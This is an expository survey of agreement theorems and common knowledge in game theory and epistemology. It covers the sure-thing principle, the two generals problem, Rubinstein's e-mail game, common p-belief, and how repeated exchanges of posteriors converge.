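The economists Jonathan Cave (1983) and Michael Bacharach (1985) independently extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions. Aumann illustrated their result with a story that he credited to Bacharach and that Bonanno and Nehring reproduce. A police chief assigns two detectives, Alice and Bob, to a murder and orders them to work separately. They went to the same police school, so they would reach the same conclusion from the same clues, but they will probably find different clues. The night before they must decide whom to arrest, they meet in the locker room and tell each other only whom they plan to arrest. If their plans are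 then common knowledge, both detectives plan to arrest the same person.

At school, Alice and Bob learned a *decision procedure*, a rule $D$ that assigns an action to every possible body of evidence. We represent each body of evidence by the set of states it leaves open. Agents are *like-minded* if they have the same $D$. This is a lot to have in common, because $D$ depends on the agents' priors, aims and decision rules.

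Cave and Bacharach also needed $D$ to satisfy a version of the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954. In Savage's example, a businessman considering a property before a presidential election would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He concludes that he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. In Cave and Bacharach's version, if $D$ gives the same action for each of several events that do not overlap, it also gives that action for their union. If Alice would arrest the butler whether a bloodstain was type A, B, AB or O, she should arrest him without waiting for the laboratory to identify the type.

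The proof follows the one for probabilities. If it is common knowledge that Alice will take action $x$, then $D$ gives $x$ for each of her groups in $M$. By the sure-thing condition, $D(M) = x$. If it is also common knowledge that Bob will take action $y$, the same reasoning gives $D(M) = y$. A procedure gives only one action for $M$, so $x = y$. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the action is to state the probability of $A$ given the evidence. Adding up the groups, as in the proof above, shows that this procedure satisfies the sure-thing condition.

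Ties aside, both decision rules the two insurance adjusters used also satisfy the condition. If an option has the best average result in each of two separate events, it also has the best average result in their union, and the same is true of the option whose worst result is least bad. So if the adjusters share their prior and aims and both use the same one of these rules, they can't have common knowledge that one will pay and the other will refuse, though they can if they use different rules.

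### Decisions on evidence that nobody could have

In 1990, the computer scientists Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum argued that the sure-thing condition is much stronger than the bloodstain example suggests. Bonanno and Nehring describe one of Moses and Nachum's cases, in which the police know that one of three suspects, A, B or C, committed a murder. An officer who knows the culprit indicts that person. An officer who has ruled out exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first alphabetically. An officer who has ruled out nobody makes no arrest.

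Columbo has ruled out only C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues, so he plans no arrest. Columbo tells Maigret his plan, but this doesn't help Maigret rule anyone out, because Columbo would also arrest A if he had ruled out only B. They follow the same procedure and each knows what the other will do, but they do different things.

The theorem is still valid because the procedure breaks the sure-thing condition, even though it looks like a reasonable rule for a police force. A state has to be a full description, which includes what Columbo has found out. "Columbo has ruled out only C" and "Columbo has ruled out only B" are therefore separate events that cannot both be true. Columbo would arrest A in either case, so the condition requires the same from an officer who knows only that one of them is true. Maigret is in that position, but under the procedure he arrests nobody. The procedure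 seems to satisfy the condition when only the sets of suspects are considered, because it never gives the same action for two sets that do not overlap. It gives "arrest A" for both {A,B} and {A,C}, but those sets share a member, so the condition doesn't cover them.

Moses and Nachum also objected that Cave and Bacharach's conditions depend on what agents would do with evidence they could never have. Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, explains how this happens. Suppose Alice knows the blood type in every state. To apply the sure-thing condition, we have to ask what she would do if she knew only that it was one of the four types, but that is not her evidence in any state. Like-mindedness has the same problem because it requires Alice to have a decision for every group in Bob's partition, including groups that are not in hers and so could never be her evidence.

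We can't fix this by adding a state to Alice's partition in which she simply knows less, for a reason Samet (2010) gives in *Agreeing to disagree*. When Alice doesn't know that the blood is type O, she knows that she doesn't know it, and she would lack this knowledge if she knew the blood was type O. In a partition model, whenever an agent's knowledge differs between two states, she knows something in each that she doesn't know in the other.

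The objection is to how Cave and Bacharach built their model, and it leaves open whether like-minded people can agree to differ. In *Agreeing on Decisions*, Aumann and Hart accept that Moses and Nachum found a flaw and offer a corrected version of the theorem. Tarbush's solution adds imaginary states in which an agent secretly knows less while everyone else's information stays the same. The agent can then have a decision for each of those states, and the theorem holds again.

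### Following someone who knows more

Samet compares two people in the same state, which avoids asking what one person would do in a state where she knew less. Bob goes home at five every day and Alice keeps working on the case into the night, so Bob knows that she has all his evidence and perhaps more. If he also knows whom she has decided to arrest, he should make the same decision, because he would have reached it himself with her evidence. Samet calls this the *interpersonal sure-thing principle*. An agent who knows that another agent knows at least as much, and knows what that agent has decided, makes the same decision.

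This principle is not enough when each detective has clues that the other lacks, because then neither can defer to the other. Samet therefore adds a third detective, E. P. Dummy, who went to the same school but gets all his information from television. It is common knowledge that Alice and Bob each know everything Dummy knows, so adding him gives them no reason to change their decisions. Samet requires that Dummy can be given a decision without violating the interpersonal principle.

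The proof then assumes that Dummy knows exactly what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If their decisions are common knowledge, Dummy knows both. He also knows that Alice and Bob each know at least as much as he does, so he makes the same decision as each of them. He can make only one decision, so Alice and Bob must have made the same one.

It is easy to see that Maigret breaks Samet's principle, because he knows that Columbo has at least as much evidence as he does and has decided to arrest A, but he doesn't make the same decision. We no longer need to ask what Columbo would do with evidence he could never have. Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, adds the advantage that Samet's result, unlike Bacharach's, doesn't depend on how we describe the states.

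Adding Dummy is a stronger assumption if agents can have false beliefs. Tarbush considers two agents, one always certain that a claim is true and the other always certain that it is false. In the version of the theorem that allows false beliefs, adding Dummy forces them to take the same action. Tarbush finds this worrying. One explanation he considers is that Dummy's presence makes everyone's decisions independent of the claim, which would make their agreement trivial.

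Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, later found a condition equivalent to agreement. Suppose Alice would make one decision across several situations, and Bob would make one decision across several others. The condition requires their decisions to match if what Alice knows in all of her situations is the same as what Bob knows in all of his. The idea is that whatever varies between the situations is irrelevant to the decision. Samet stresses that following someone who knows more makes sense only if the two have the same interests, like doctors who both want what is best for their patient.

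Copying a better-informed partner can be wrong even when both people want the same outcome. If two doctors must choose one treatment, the best treatment for the patient is the same whichever doctor chooses it. But suppose Ana and Ben must leave a room by different doors, and Ben knows that Ana will take the first door and that she knows at least as much as he does. Under Samet's principle he would also take the first door, and they would fail. He should take the second, because the value of his choice depends on hers.

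Even when the agents need to match, the theorem does not pick out the best match. If two players of Hi-Lo both plan to choose B and this is common knowledge, they have agreed on an action, as like-minded agents must, but they get the worse of the two matching results. The theorem also assumes that the agents' plans are already common knowledge, and Liz and Robert's plans were not when they lost each other in the store.

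## Coordinating without full common knowledge (from 1978)

Liz and Robert could have agreed on a floor if they had been able to talk. Agents who can only exchange unreliable messages find it much harder to make a plan common knowledge. The computer scientist Jim Gray described this problem in 1978 as a story about two generals. He was writing about databases, where two computers must either both record a transaction or both leave it out. In a 1990 paper, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed the problem in terms of common knowledge.

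### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time they win, but a division that attacks alone suffers a catastrophic defeat. The two generals, North and South, can communicate only through a messenger who must cross the enemy camp and may not get through. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will.

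North sends the message "I will attack at dawn". If it arrives, South knows the plan, but North doesn't know that South knows it. So South sends a confirmation. If that arrives, North knows that South knows the plan, but South doesn't know that the confirmation arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know whether it arrived.

This never produces common knowledge. Suppose each general answers every message he receives until one goes missing, and let the state be the number of messages that arrive. North can't tell state 0 from state 1, because in both he sends one message and hears nothing back. Similarly, South can't tell 1 from 2, North can't tell 2 from 3, and so on. The ant from Liang's picture can therefore walk from any state down to 0, where South has never heard of the plan. So it is never common knowledge that South has heard of it, however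 many messages arrive.

The generals' actions follow by induction. In state 0, South has heard nothing and stays in camp. North can't be sure that the state isn't 0, so he stays in camp too. Now suppose that neither general attacks in state $n$. One of them can't tell state $n$ from state $n+1$, so in state $n+1$ he can't be sure that the other will attack, and he doesn't attack. The other general would then be attacking alone, so he doesn't attack either. So they never attack. Cleverer messages don't help, because the last message to arrive could always have gone missing.

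In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines the generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages weren't enough. He thinks attacking after a few would clearly be reasonable. The trouble may be that the generals insist on certainty, and commanders who could weigh risks might do better.

### The e-mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which the players weigh risks and still fail to coordinate. In Lederman's version, Row and Column each choose A or B. A always gives 0, and what B gives depends on a fair coin. On tails, a player who chooses B loses 2 whatever the other does. On heads, both players get 1 if both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses 2.

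If the coin has landed heads and a player gives probability $q$ to the other choosing B, then B is worth

$$q - 2(1-q) = 3q - 2$$

on average. It is better than A only if $q$ is more than 2/3, and exactly as good at 2/3. The same threshold applies to a general who gains 1 from a joint attack and loses 2 by attacking alone.

Only Row sees the coin. If it lands heads, his computer sends an e-mail to Column's computer, and each computer automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a 1 in 10 chance of being lost. When the exchange stops, each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

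Row chooses A on tails, because B can only lose him money. If Column's computer has sent nothing, either the coin landed tails or it landed heads and the first message went missing. She gives tails a probability of 10/11, so she chooses A as well.

Now suppose that Row's computer has sent one message. Either the message was lost, which has a probability of 1/10, or it arrived and Column's reply was lost, which has a probability of 9/10 × 1/10, or 9/100. Since Row has received no reply, he gives the first explanation a probability of 10/19. If it is correct, Column's computer has sent nothing and she chooses A. So even if she would choose B in the other case, Row would lose 11/19 on average by choosing B, and he chooses A. Column can work this out, so she chooses A if her computer has sent one message, and the same argument then applies to each higher number of messages in turn.

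| Player | Messages sent | The other player certainly chooses A if | Probability of this | Best possible average from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 0 | the coin landed tails | 10/11 | −19/11 |
| Row | 1 | his first message went missing | 10/19 | −11/19 |
| Column | 1 | her first message went missing | 10/19 | −11/19 |
| Row | 2 | his second message went missing | 10/19 | −11/19 |

If both screens show 50, both players are certain that the coin landed heads, certain that the other is certain, and so on for many levels. They still both choose A and get nothing. A more reliable network doesn't help. If each message is lost with probability $\varepsilon$, a player who has sent at least one message believes with probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$ that the last one was lost. This is always more than half, so the probability that the other player chooses B can't reach the 2/3 that B requires.

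The size of the penalty matters, however. If the penalty for choosing B alone were only 1/2, the threshold would be 1/3, so Row's 9/19 would be enough, and both players could choose B as soon as their own computers had sent a message. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once.

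### How confirmations do harm

Suppose we switch off the automatic replies. On heads, Row's computer sends one message, which arrives with probability 9/10. Row plans to choose B on heads, and Column plans to choose B if she gets the message. Row then expects 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, from choosing B. If Column gets the message, she is certain that Row will choose B, so she expects 1. Neither would do better by changing plans, so they can coordinate with one unreliable message, although they couldn't when the computers kept replying automatically.

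When replies are enabled and Row receives none, the chance that his message arrived falls from 9/10 to 9/19. Column can work out that he would then decide against the risky action, which gives her a reason to do the same after one message, and the same reasoning applies to each further message.

It also matters that Row learns about the coin first. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can then coordinate on B if messages go missing rarely enough. Suppose that on heads the mediator sends each player a separate message, and each message has a 1 in 10 chance of going missing. A player who gets a message believes with probability 9/10 that the other player got one too. That is well above 2/3, so both can choose B when they hear from the mediator.

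### Common p-belief

The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet explained in 1989 what kind of approximate common knowledge players need. An agent *p-believes* an event if they give it a probability of at least $p$. According to *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999), Monderer and Samet defined an event as *common p-belief* if both agents p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end.

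We can identify common p-belief without checking every level. An event is *p-evident* if both agents p-believe it whenever it happens. A claim is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened and both agents p-believe the claim whenever that event happens. Suppose North sends one message that arrives with probability 0.9, and South sends no reply. Then "the message arrived" is 0.9-evident, because whenever the message arrives, South is certain that it did and North gives this probability 0.9. The message's arrival is therefore common 0.9-belief as soon as the messenger reaches South. Since 0.9 is more than 2/3, North can attack and South can join him.

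In the e-mail game, by contrast, no set of states in which the coin landed heads is p-evident for any $p$ of 1/2 or more. At the state in the set with the fewest messages, one of the players thinks it more likely than not that there was one message fewer or that the coin landed tails, and so gives the whole set a probability below one half. Exchanging more messages gives the players more levels of certainty that the coin landed heads, but they need common p-belief at 2/3, which requires a probability of at least 2/3 at every level, and no number of messages achieves that.

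The word "both" in the definition matters, as an example from Morris shows. We can again picture a die rolled under a cup. Ana's partition is {1,2}, {3}, {4}, {5,6} and Ben's is {1,3,4}, {2,5,6}. The event is "3 or less", and $p$ is 0.6. If the die shows 3, Ana p-believes the event, she p-believes that Ben p-believes it, she p-believes that he p-believes that she does, and so on forever. The same is true of the chain that starts with Ben. But the event is not common 0.6-belief. Both of them p-believe it when the roll is 1 or 3, and the only roll at which both p-believe that they both do is 3. The next level fails because Ben never gives 3 a probability above 1/3.

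This can't happen with certainty, because someone who is certain of two things is also certain of their combination, whereas someone who gives each a probability of 0.6 may give the combination much less. Morris constructs cases where the chain of "Ana believes that Ben believes that Ana believes" almost always holds at a very high probability, while common belief fails at every probability above 1/2.

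Morris also points out that more information can reduce the level of common p-belief. Suppose the screens in the e-mail game showed only whether a player's computer had sent at least five messages. If Row saw that his computer had, he would believe with probability 9/10 that Column's had too, and both could choose B. People who don't count confirmations past five could coordinate in the same way, if they expect each other not to count past five either.

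Common p-belief makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it. If each general expects the other to stay in camp whatever the messenger brings, both are right to stay. Similarly, both players in Hi-Lo are right to choose the worse option if each expects the other to choose it.

### How far apart opinions can be

Monderer and Samet also used common p-belief to extend Aumann's agreement theorem. If two agents have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common p-belief, the posteriors can differ by at most $2(1-p)$. Zvika Neeman later tightened the limit to $1-p$, which lowers it from 0.10 to 0.05 when $p = 0.95$.

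In the school example, the classes and the buses carried exactly the same pupils, so the share with glasses had to be the same in both. Now suppose that at least 95% of the pupils in the classes take the buses, and at least 95% of the pupils on the buses come from the classes. If 60% of the pupils who belong to both groups wear glasses, the share in the classes is at least 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. It is at most 62%, which it reaches if 5% of the pupils in the classes don't take a bus and all of them wear glasses. The same limits apply to the share on the buses, so the two shares can't be more than five percentage points apart.

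The general argument is the same. Let $F$ be a set of Ana's groups in which her posterior for $A$ is always $x$, and $G$ a set of Ben's groups in which his is always $y$. If the posteriors are common p-belief, we can choose these sets so that $P(G \mid F)$ and $P(F \mid G)$ are both at least $p$. Let $r$ be the probability of $A$ where the sets overlap. At least a share $p$ of $F$ lies in the overlap, and in the rest of $F$ the probability of $A$ could be anything from 0 to 1. So

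$$pr \le x \le pr + (1-p)$$

and $y$ lies between the same limits. If $p$ is 1, $x$ and $y$ are equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

This proof uses only the total overlap between $F$ and $G$, whereas coordination requires Ana to expect a large overlap in every one of her groups. Morris shows that near-agreement needs only *weak* common p-belief, which means that the event is common p-belief or would be if the agents ignored some of their information. So after a long string of confirmations, two people may still be unable to attack together, even though they can't disagree by much.

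Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure the distance from common knowledge with two numbers. Suppose an event $B$ has happened. The number $\delta$ limits how far $B$ is from something that each agent can recognise, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much of $B$ falls outside the event that they are supposed to know. Both are proportions of the probability of $B$. If what they nearly know is each other's posteriors, and $3\delta + 2\varepsilon$ is at most 1, the posteriors differ by at most

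$$\frac{2\delta + \varepsilon}{1 + \delta}$$

This doesn't improve on Neeman's limit. In their terms, common 0.95-belief makes $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ both 1/19, and the formula gives 0.15. But their theorem also covers quantities that vary continuously, whereas earlier results of this kind covered only models whose states can be listed. An exact posterior often has probability zero in a continuous model, so they let the agents know only a range for each other's posterior. If these ranges are common knowledge in the full sense, they must overlap.

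They also consider agents who keep announcing their posteriors over a noisy channel. If the variance of the noise never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the average squared difference between the agents' final estimates of a quantity $X$ is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon \, \mathrm{Var}(X)}$. This bound can be weak. For an event that starts at a probability of 1/2, it still allows a typical difference of ten percentage points when the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

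### Messages that always arrive

Common knowledge can fail even when no message goes missing. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) considers a message that always arrives, after either one or two seconds, but whose receiver doesn't know when it was sent. If Liz texts Robert, she knows two seconds later that he has the message. But it may have only just arrived, in which case Robert would think it possible that she sent it one second ago and can't yet be sure he has it. So Liz doesn't know that Robert knows that she knows he has it. After another second she does, but the next level of knowledge about each other's knowledge is still missing, and some level will be missing however long they wait.

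Halpern and Moses had found the general reason. When a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so everyone must come to know this at the same instant. Any uncertainty about timing makes that impossible. Gonczarowski and Moses note that nothing new people say in a video meeting becomes common knowledge, because the delay on the line varies. Even two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it, because their brains take slightly different times to register the handshake.

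They propose tying each person's knowledge to an event instead of a moment. Under their definition, the message is common knowledge if Liz, when she sends it, knows that Robert, when he receives it, will know that Liz, when she sent it, knew, and so on without end. If nobody's knowledge changes over time, this is the same as the usual definition. They also prove a version of the agreement theorem for their definition.

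The new definition works well for generals with a reliable messenger. Suppose that around noon one general learns that conditions will be right for an attack at sundown, and each army needs an hour to prepare. The messenger always arrives, but takes between one and two hours, and neither general has an accurate clock. Under the usual definition, the news doesn't become common knowledge before sundown, so generals who waited for common knowledge would miss the battle. Under the new definition, the news is common knowledge between the first general when she sends the messenger and the second general when the messenger reaches him, so each can start preparing then.

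Gonczarowski and Moses have shown that simultaneity is unnecessary, but their result doesn't solve the problem of Gray's generals, whose messages can go missing. Their new definition needs two events that either both happen, perhaps at different times, or both fail to happen. Sending and receiving a message don't qualify, because a message can be sent and never received. Gonczarowski and Moses say that their kind of common knowledge doesn't arise in the e-mail game.

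### Does coordination need common knowledge?

Many writers have concluded from the generals and the e-mail game that people need common knowledge to coordinate. Lederman instead thinks the models go wrong by assuming that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

He shows what follows from this assumption. Suppose both generals attack, and a rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will. Then North believes that South is attacking and knows that he himself is attacking, so he believes that both are, and South believes the same. If North also believes that South is rational, he can infer that South believes both are attacking. If it is common belief that they are rational, they can repeat this inference forever, so they can attack only if it is common belief that they will.

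The argument requires belief in rationality at every level. Lederman imagines two generals who have never met, and each thinks the other might be a fanatic who would attack regardless of the losses. Even if messages persuade each that the other is sensible, North may still suspect that South suspects him of being a fanatic. A sensible general can then have good reason to attack.

The same idea works in the e-mail game. Lederman adds a rash type of Row, who chooses B after sending one message even though he expects to lose by it. Suppose Column thinks there is a 60% chance that Row is rash, and that any Row will choose B after sending two messages. If her computer has sent one message, she thinks Row will choose B with probability 15/19, so her expected payoff from B is 7/19. The sensible type of Row can now choose B after two messages, because Column may well have chosen it after one. Two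 rational players can therefore coordinate even when each is certain that the other is rational, because Row isn't sure that Column is certain he is rational.

Lederman's models show that players can coordinate rationally without common knowledge of the plan. But in his solution, players who understand each other perfectly do worse than players who have doubts, so it is little help to agents who know that they reason alike. Such agents might do better by choosing a rule for the whole game. If the coin lands heads, the rule "choose B if your computer has sent a message" gives average payoffs of 0.7 to Row and 0.9 to Column, while always choosing A gives both of them 0. But Row has to stick to the rule even when no reply comes, and at that point he expects to lose 11/19 by doing so.

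A more radical objection is that common knowledge never occurs outside a model. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone is certain that everyone else knows it, so any doubt about whether Robert was listening rules it out. People always have some such doubt, yet they still meet for dinner. On this view, common knowledge can't be what makes coordination possible, and it matters less than its proponents claim.

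The objection is right that coordination rarely depends on certainty. The impossibility proof still applies to Gray's databases, where the designer wants a guarantee that the two records will never differ. Generals who can accept a small risk need only common p-belief with p above their threshold, and one fairly reliable message can provide it. But the e-mail game shows that players can lack even common p-belief after any number of messages, so coordination still depends on how people learn a fact.

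Experiments suggest that people don't follow the reasoning in the e-mail game to the end. According to Lederman, people who play close variants of the game for the first time often choose B after only a few messages. The most popular explanation uses *level-k* models, in which each player can carry the reasoning only a limited number of steps. The players in these models lack common knowledge of rationality, which fits Lederman's diagnosis. He notes, though, that the models don't test the other assumptions he could have dropped.

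People do seem to respond to common knowledge, however. In one experiment Lederman cites, published in 2014, the psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker asked people to choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they got only if the partner also chose to work together. More people took the risk when the payoffs were common knowledge than when only they knew them, or when both partners knew them but their knowledge of what the other knew stopped at some level. The result fits common p-belief equally well, because a public announcement also makes each person more confident that the other will cooperate. It therefore doesn't show that the participants had common knowledge in the strict sense.

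## Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions (from 1982)

Aumann's theorem applies only once the agents' posteriors are common knowledge, and it does not explain how they could become so. John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis came across the theorem as students in 1977, and they recall that neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), they proved that two agents with a common prior and finite partitions can reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their posteriors and revising them.

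Ana first states her posterior for an event. Ben rules out every state in which she would have stated a different number, then states his own revised posterior. Ana does the same with his number, and so on. In the earlier example of a die under a cup, the event was "2 or 3" and the die showed 3. Ana's group is {1,2,3}, so she says "2/3". Ben's group is {3,4}, and he knows that she would have said "0" after a roll of 4, so the roll must be 3 and he says "1". He would have said "1/2" if the roll had been 1 or 2, so Ana now also knows that it is 3.

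This requires both of them to be honest and to know each other's partitions, so that each can work out what the other would have said in states that didn't occur.

The process has to end because every informative announcement rules out at least one of the speaker's original groups. The true group is never ruled out, so if Ana has $n_1$ groups and Ben has $n_2$, there can be at most $(n_1 - 1) + (n_2 - 1)$ informative announcements. The number of rounds in which anyone learns anything is therefore less than $n_1 + n_2$, the bound Liang gives. After a round in which nobody learns anything, each agent would state the same number in every state that is still possible. Their posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. The bound can be very large for agents with a great deal of evidence, and computer scientists later looked for faster procedures.

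### Rounds in which nothing seems to happen

Two people can make progress even while repeating conflicting opinions to each other. Liang's example has nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Ana's groups are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and Ben's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The event is {3,4}, the true state is 1, and Ana and Ben speak at the same time.

Ana says "1/3" and Ben says "1/2". Neither learns anything about the state. Her answer shows that her group is {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but Ben knew that already. His answer shows that his group is {1,2,3,4}, which Ana already knew because all three states she thinks possible are in it. So they say "1/3" and "1/2" again. Ben does learn something from Ana's second answer. If her group had been {4,5,6}, she would have learned from his first answer that the state was 4, and she would now have said "1". Since she didn't, her group must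 be {1,2,3}, and in the third round he says "1/3" too.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number *n*, two agents can repeat the same conflicting posteriors for *n* − 1 steps and then agree at step *n*.

*Rational Dialogues* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, contains a case in which the two people agree from the start, keep repeating themselves, and then both change their minds. We can describe it as a lottery with 176 tickets. Each ticket belongs to one row and one column of a grid, and either wins or loses. Someone draws a ticket at random and tells Ana its row and Ben its column. The event is that the ticket wins.

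| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 winners, 3 losers | none | 24 losers | none | none |
| Row 2 | none | 3 winners | 9 losers | none | none |
| Row 3 | 24 losers | 8 winners | none | none | none |
| Row 4 | none | none | 12 winners | none | 36 losers |
| Row 5 | none | 33 losers | 3 losers | 12 winners | none |

The ticket is in row 1 and column 1. A quarter of the tickets in every row are winners, so Ben learns nothing about the row when Ana says "1/4". Ben also says "1/4", because column 1 has 9 winners among its 36 tickets. His answer rules out columns 4 and 5, where he would have been certain. Ana says "1/4" again, which rules out rows 4 and 5, where she would now be certain. Ben's second "1/4" rules out columns 2 and 3 in the same way. Ana now knows the ticket is in the top left cell, where 9 of the 12 tickets are winners,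 so she says "3/4" and Ben agrees.

A listener would have heard Ana and Ben say "1/4" a total of four times and then jump to 3/4 for no apparent reason. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite conversation could be rational in this sense. Ana and Ben could state any sequence of probabilities, as long as once one of them says 0 or 1, both give that same answer from then on.

Their proof builds the situation backwards. Suppose we already have a situation that produces every remark after Ana's first. We add two states to each of her groups, one where the event is true and one where it is false, and weight them so that her posterior in every group is the probability we want her to state first. Ben then learns nothing from her remark, because she would say the same thing in every group. In the added states Ben would know whether the event was true, so once he states a probability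 between 0 and 1, both can rule those states out, and the conversation continues as it did in the original situation. Columns 4 and 5 of the lottery were added this way.

So a transcript alone can rarely show that two people are failing to reason as the theory requires. An observer would also need to know what each of them knew and what prior they started from.

### Agreement without the evidence

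The earlier example of two private coins showed that agents can agree without using everything they know between them. This can also happen after they have learned something from each other. Suppose Ana and Ben each roll a die in private, and the event is that the dice add up to nine. Anyone who rolls a 1 or a 2 knows that the total isn't nine. Anyone who rolls from 3 to 6 gives the event a probability of 1/6, because exactly one roll of the other die would make nine.

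Suppose Ana rolls a 4 and Ben rolls a 6, each sees only their own die, and both announce the probability that the dice add up to nine. Both say "1/6". Their agreement wasn't common knowledge before they spoke, since for all Ana knew, Ben had rolled a 1 and would say "0". Each can now infer that the other rolled at least a 3, so both say "1/4". Neither learns anything from this second announcement, because every roll from 3 to 6 would have led to the same answer. Their posterior of 1/4 is therefore common knowledge and will never change, even though the dice add up to ten. They would also have stopped at 1/4 if Ben had rolled a 5, which would have made the total nine. In either case, showing each other the dice would have immediately given them the right answer, 0 for a total of ten or 1 for a total of nine.

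If the event is that the dice match, both say "1/6" whatever they have rolled, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other.

The result is very different if the event is that the dice add up to seven or eight. Suppose Ana and Ben both roll a 4. Someone with a 1 would need the other die to show 6, and so would say "1/6". Any other roll leaves two suitable numbers for the other die, so Ana and Ben both say "1/3", which rules out a 1 for each of them. That changes the answer someone with a 6 would give in the next round, and so on.

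| Round | Rolls each could still have | Both say | Roll that this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 2/5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 to 5 | 2/3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 or 4 | 1 | 3 |

Ana and Ben agree in all five rounds and change their minds after each of the first four. They end with the answer they would have given if they had seen both dice. Two people who had each rolled a 3 would have given the same answers as Ana and Ben for four rounds, then said "1/2", and then "0".

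Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis considered failures like the one with the nine to be rare. They showed that, with probability 1, one step of their process takes the agents to the posterior they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Exceptions occur only when different pieces of evidence happen to lead to exactly the same posterior. For instance, if each die is slightly loaded so that every face has a different probability, Ana's posterior for a match is the chance that Ben's die lands on the number she rolled, and stating it tells Ben what she rolled.

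This is mathematically correct, but it relies on people stating and hearing probabilities exactly. If the chances of the six faces all lie between 16% and 17%, Ana reveals her roll only if she gives her probability to one or two decimal places. If she says "about one in six", she reveals no more than she would with fair dice.

### When agreement does use the evidence

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, looked for conditions under which agents who agree must have used all their evidence. Their example of a "false consensus" is much like the one with the two private coins, where only someone who sees both coins can tell whether they match.

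They measure evidence in *bits*, by how much it reduces uncertainty about the event. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers were equally likely. In the coin example, Ana's and Ben's coins each provide 0 bits alone but 1 bit together.

Now suppose instead that a single coin is biased, and is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. Ana and Ben each see a different toss and want to know which way the coin is biased. One toss gives about 0.53 bits of information about the bias. Two tosses give about 0.74 bits, less than twice as much, because the second partly repeats the information from the first. If both see heads, each starts with a probability of 90% that the coin favors heads. When Ana announces this, Ben learns that both tosses were heads and raises his probability to 81/82, or nearly 99%. Ana then does the same.

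Kong and Schoenebeck call the two tosses *substitutes* because they are independent once we know which kind of coin it is. The private coins are *complements*. They are independent at first, but once we know whether they match, we can infer either one from the other.

Their main theorem is that substitutes rule out a false consensus. The agents are close to a consensus if no single agent's private evidence would be worth more than $\varepsilon$ bits to a listener who shares their prior and has heard all their announcements, but has no private evidence. If the evidence of the $n$ agents consists of substitutes, everything they have not yet revealed is then worth at most $n\varepsilon$ bits in total to that listener.

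The proof uses the facts that substitutes remain substitutes after any series of announcements, and that overlapping pieces of evidence are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. So if each of $n$ pieces is worth at most $\varepsilon$, together they are worth at most $n\varepsilon$. This holds whether the agents announced exact probabilities or only "high" or "low", provided they have come this close to a consensus.

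With complements the inequality reverses, so pieces of evidence that are each worth almost nothing may be worth a great deal together. But complements don't always lead to a false consensus. Two private dice are complements in this sense for any event, but Ana and Ben pooled their evidence completely when the question was whether the dice added up to seven or eight.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) independently proved a similar result in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. They describe substitutes as evidence with diminishing returns, and their theorem covers several measures of the distance between two opinions, including the squared difference. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls a condition of this type *rectangle substitutes*. Under this condition too, any procedure that brings the agents to agreement also brings them to the estimate they would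 reach by sharing all their information.

The distinction also affects whether people want to share their evidence. In one kind of prediction market, traders take turns revising a public forecast and are paid according to how much their revisions improve it. Kong and Schoenebeck show that a trader's average payment equals the number of bits that her evidence adds to what is already public. Suppose Ana may revise the forecast both before and after Ben. With the two tosses of one coin, she earns about 0.53 by revealing her toss first and about 0.21 by waiting until Ben has revealed his. With the private coins, she earns nothing by going first and 1 by going last. So traders have a reason to hold back evidence that is useful only in combination, and an exchange of opinions is most likely to stall in those same cases. Chen and colleagues first proved this result in 2010. It assumes that traders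 may conceal evidence but don't lie about it.

### Foreseeing disagreement

These convergence results describe how an exchange ends, but real conversations seldom reach a point where everyone is sure that nobody will change their mind again. The economist Robin Hanson also pointed out that agents who keep acquiring new private evidence between announcements may never converge. In *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002), he proved a theorem that applies at any point in a conversation, even if new evidence is still arriving. It concerns an agent who tries to say in which direction someone else will disagree with her.

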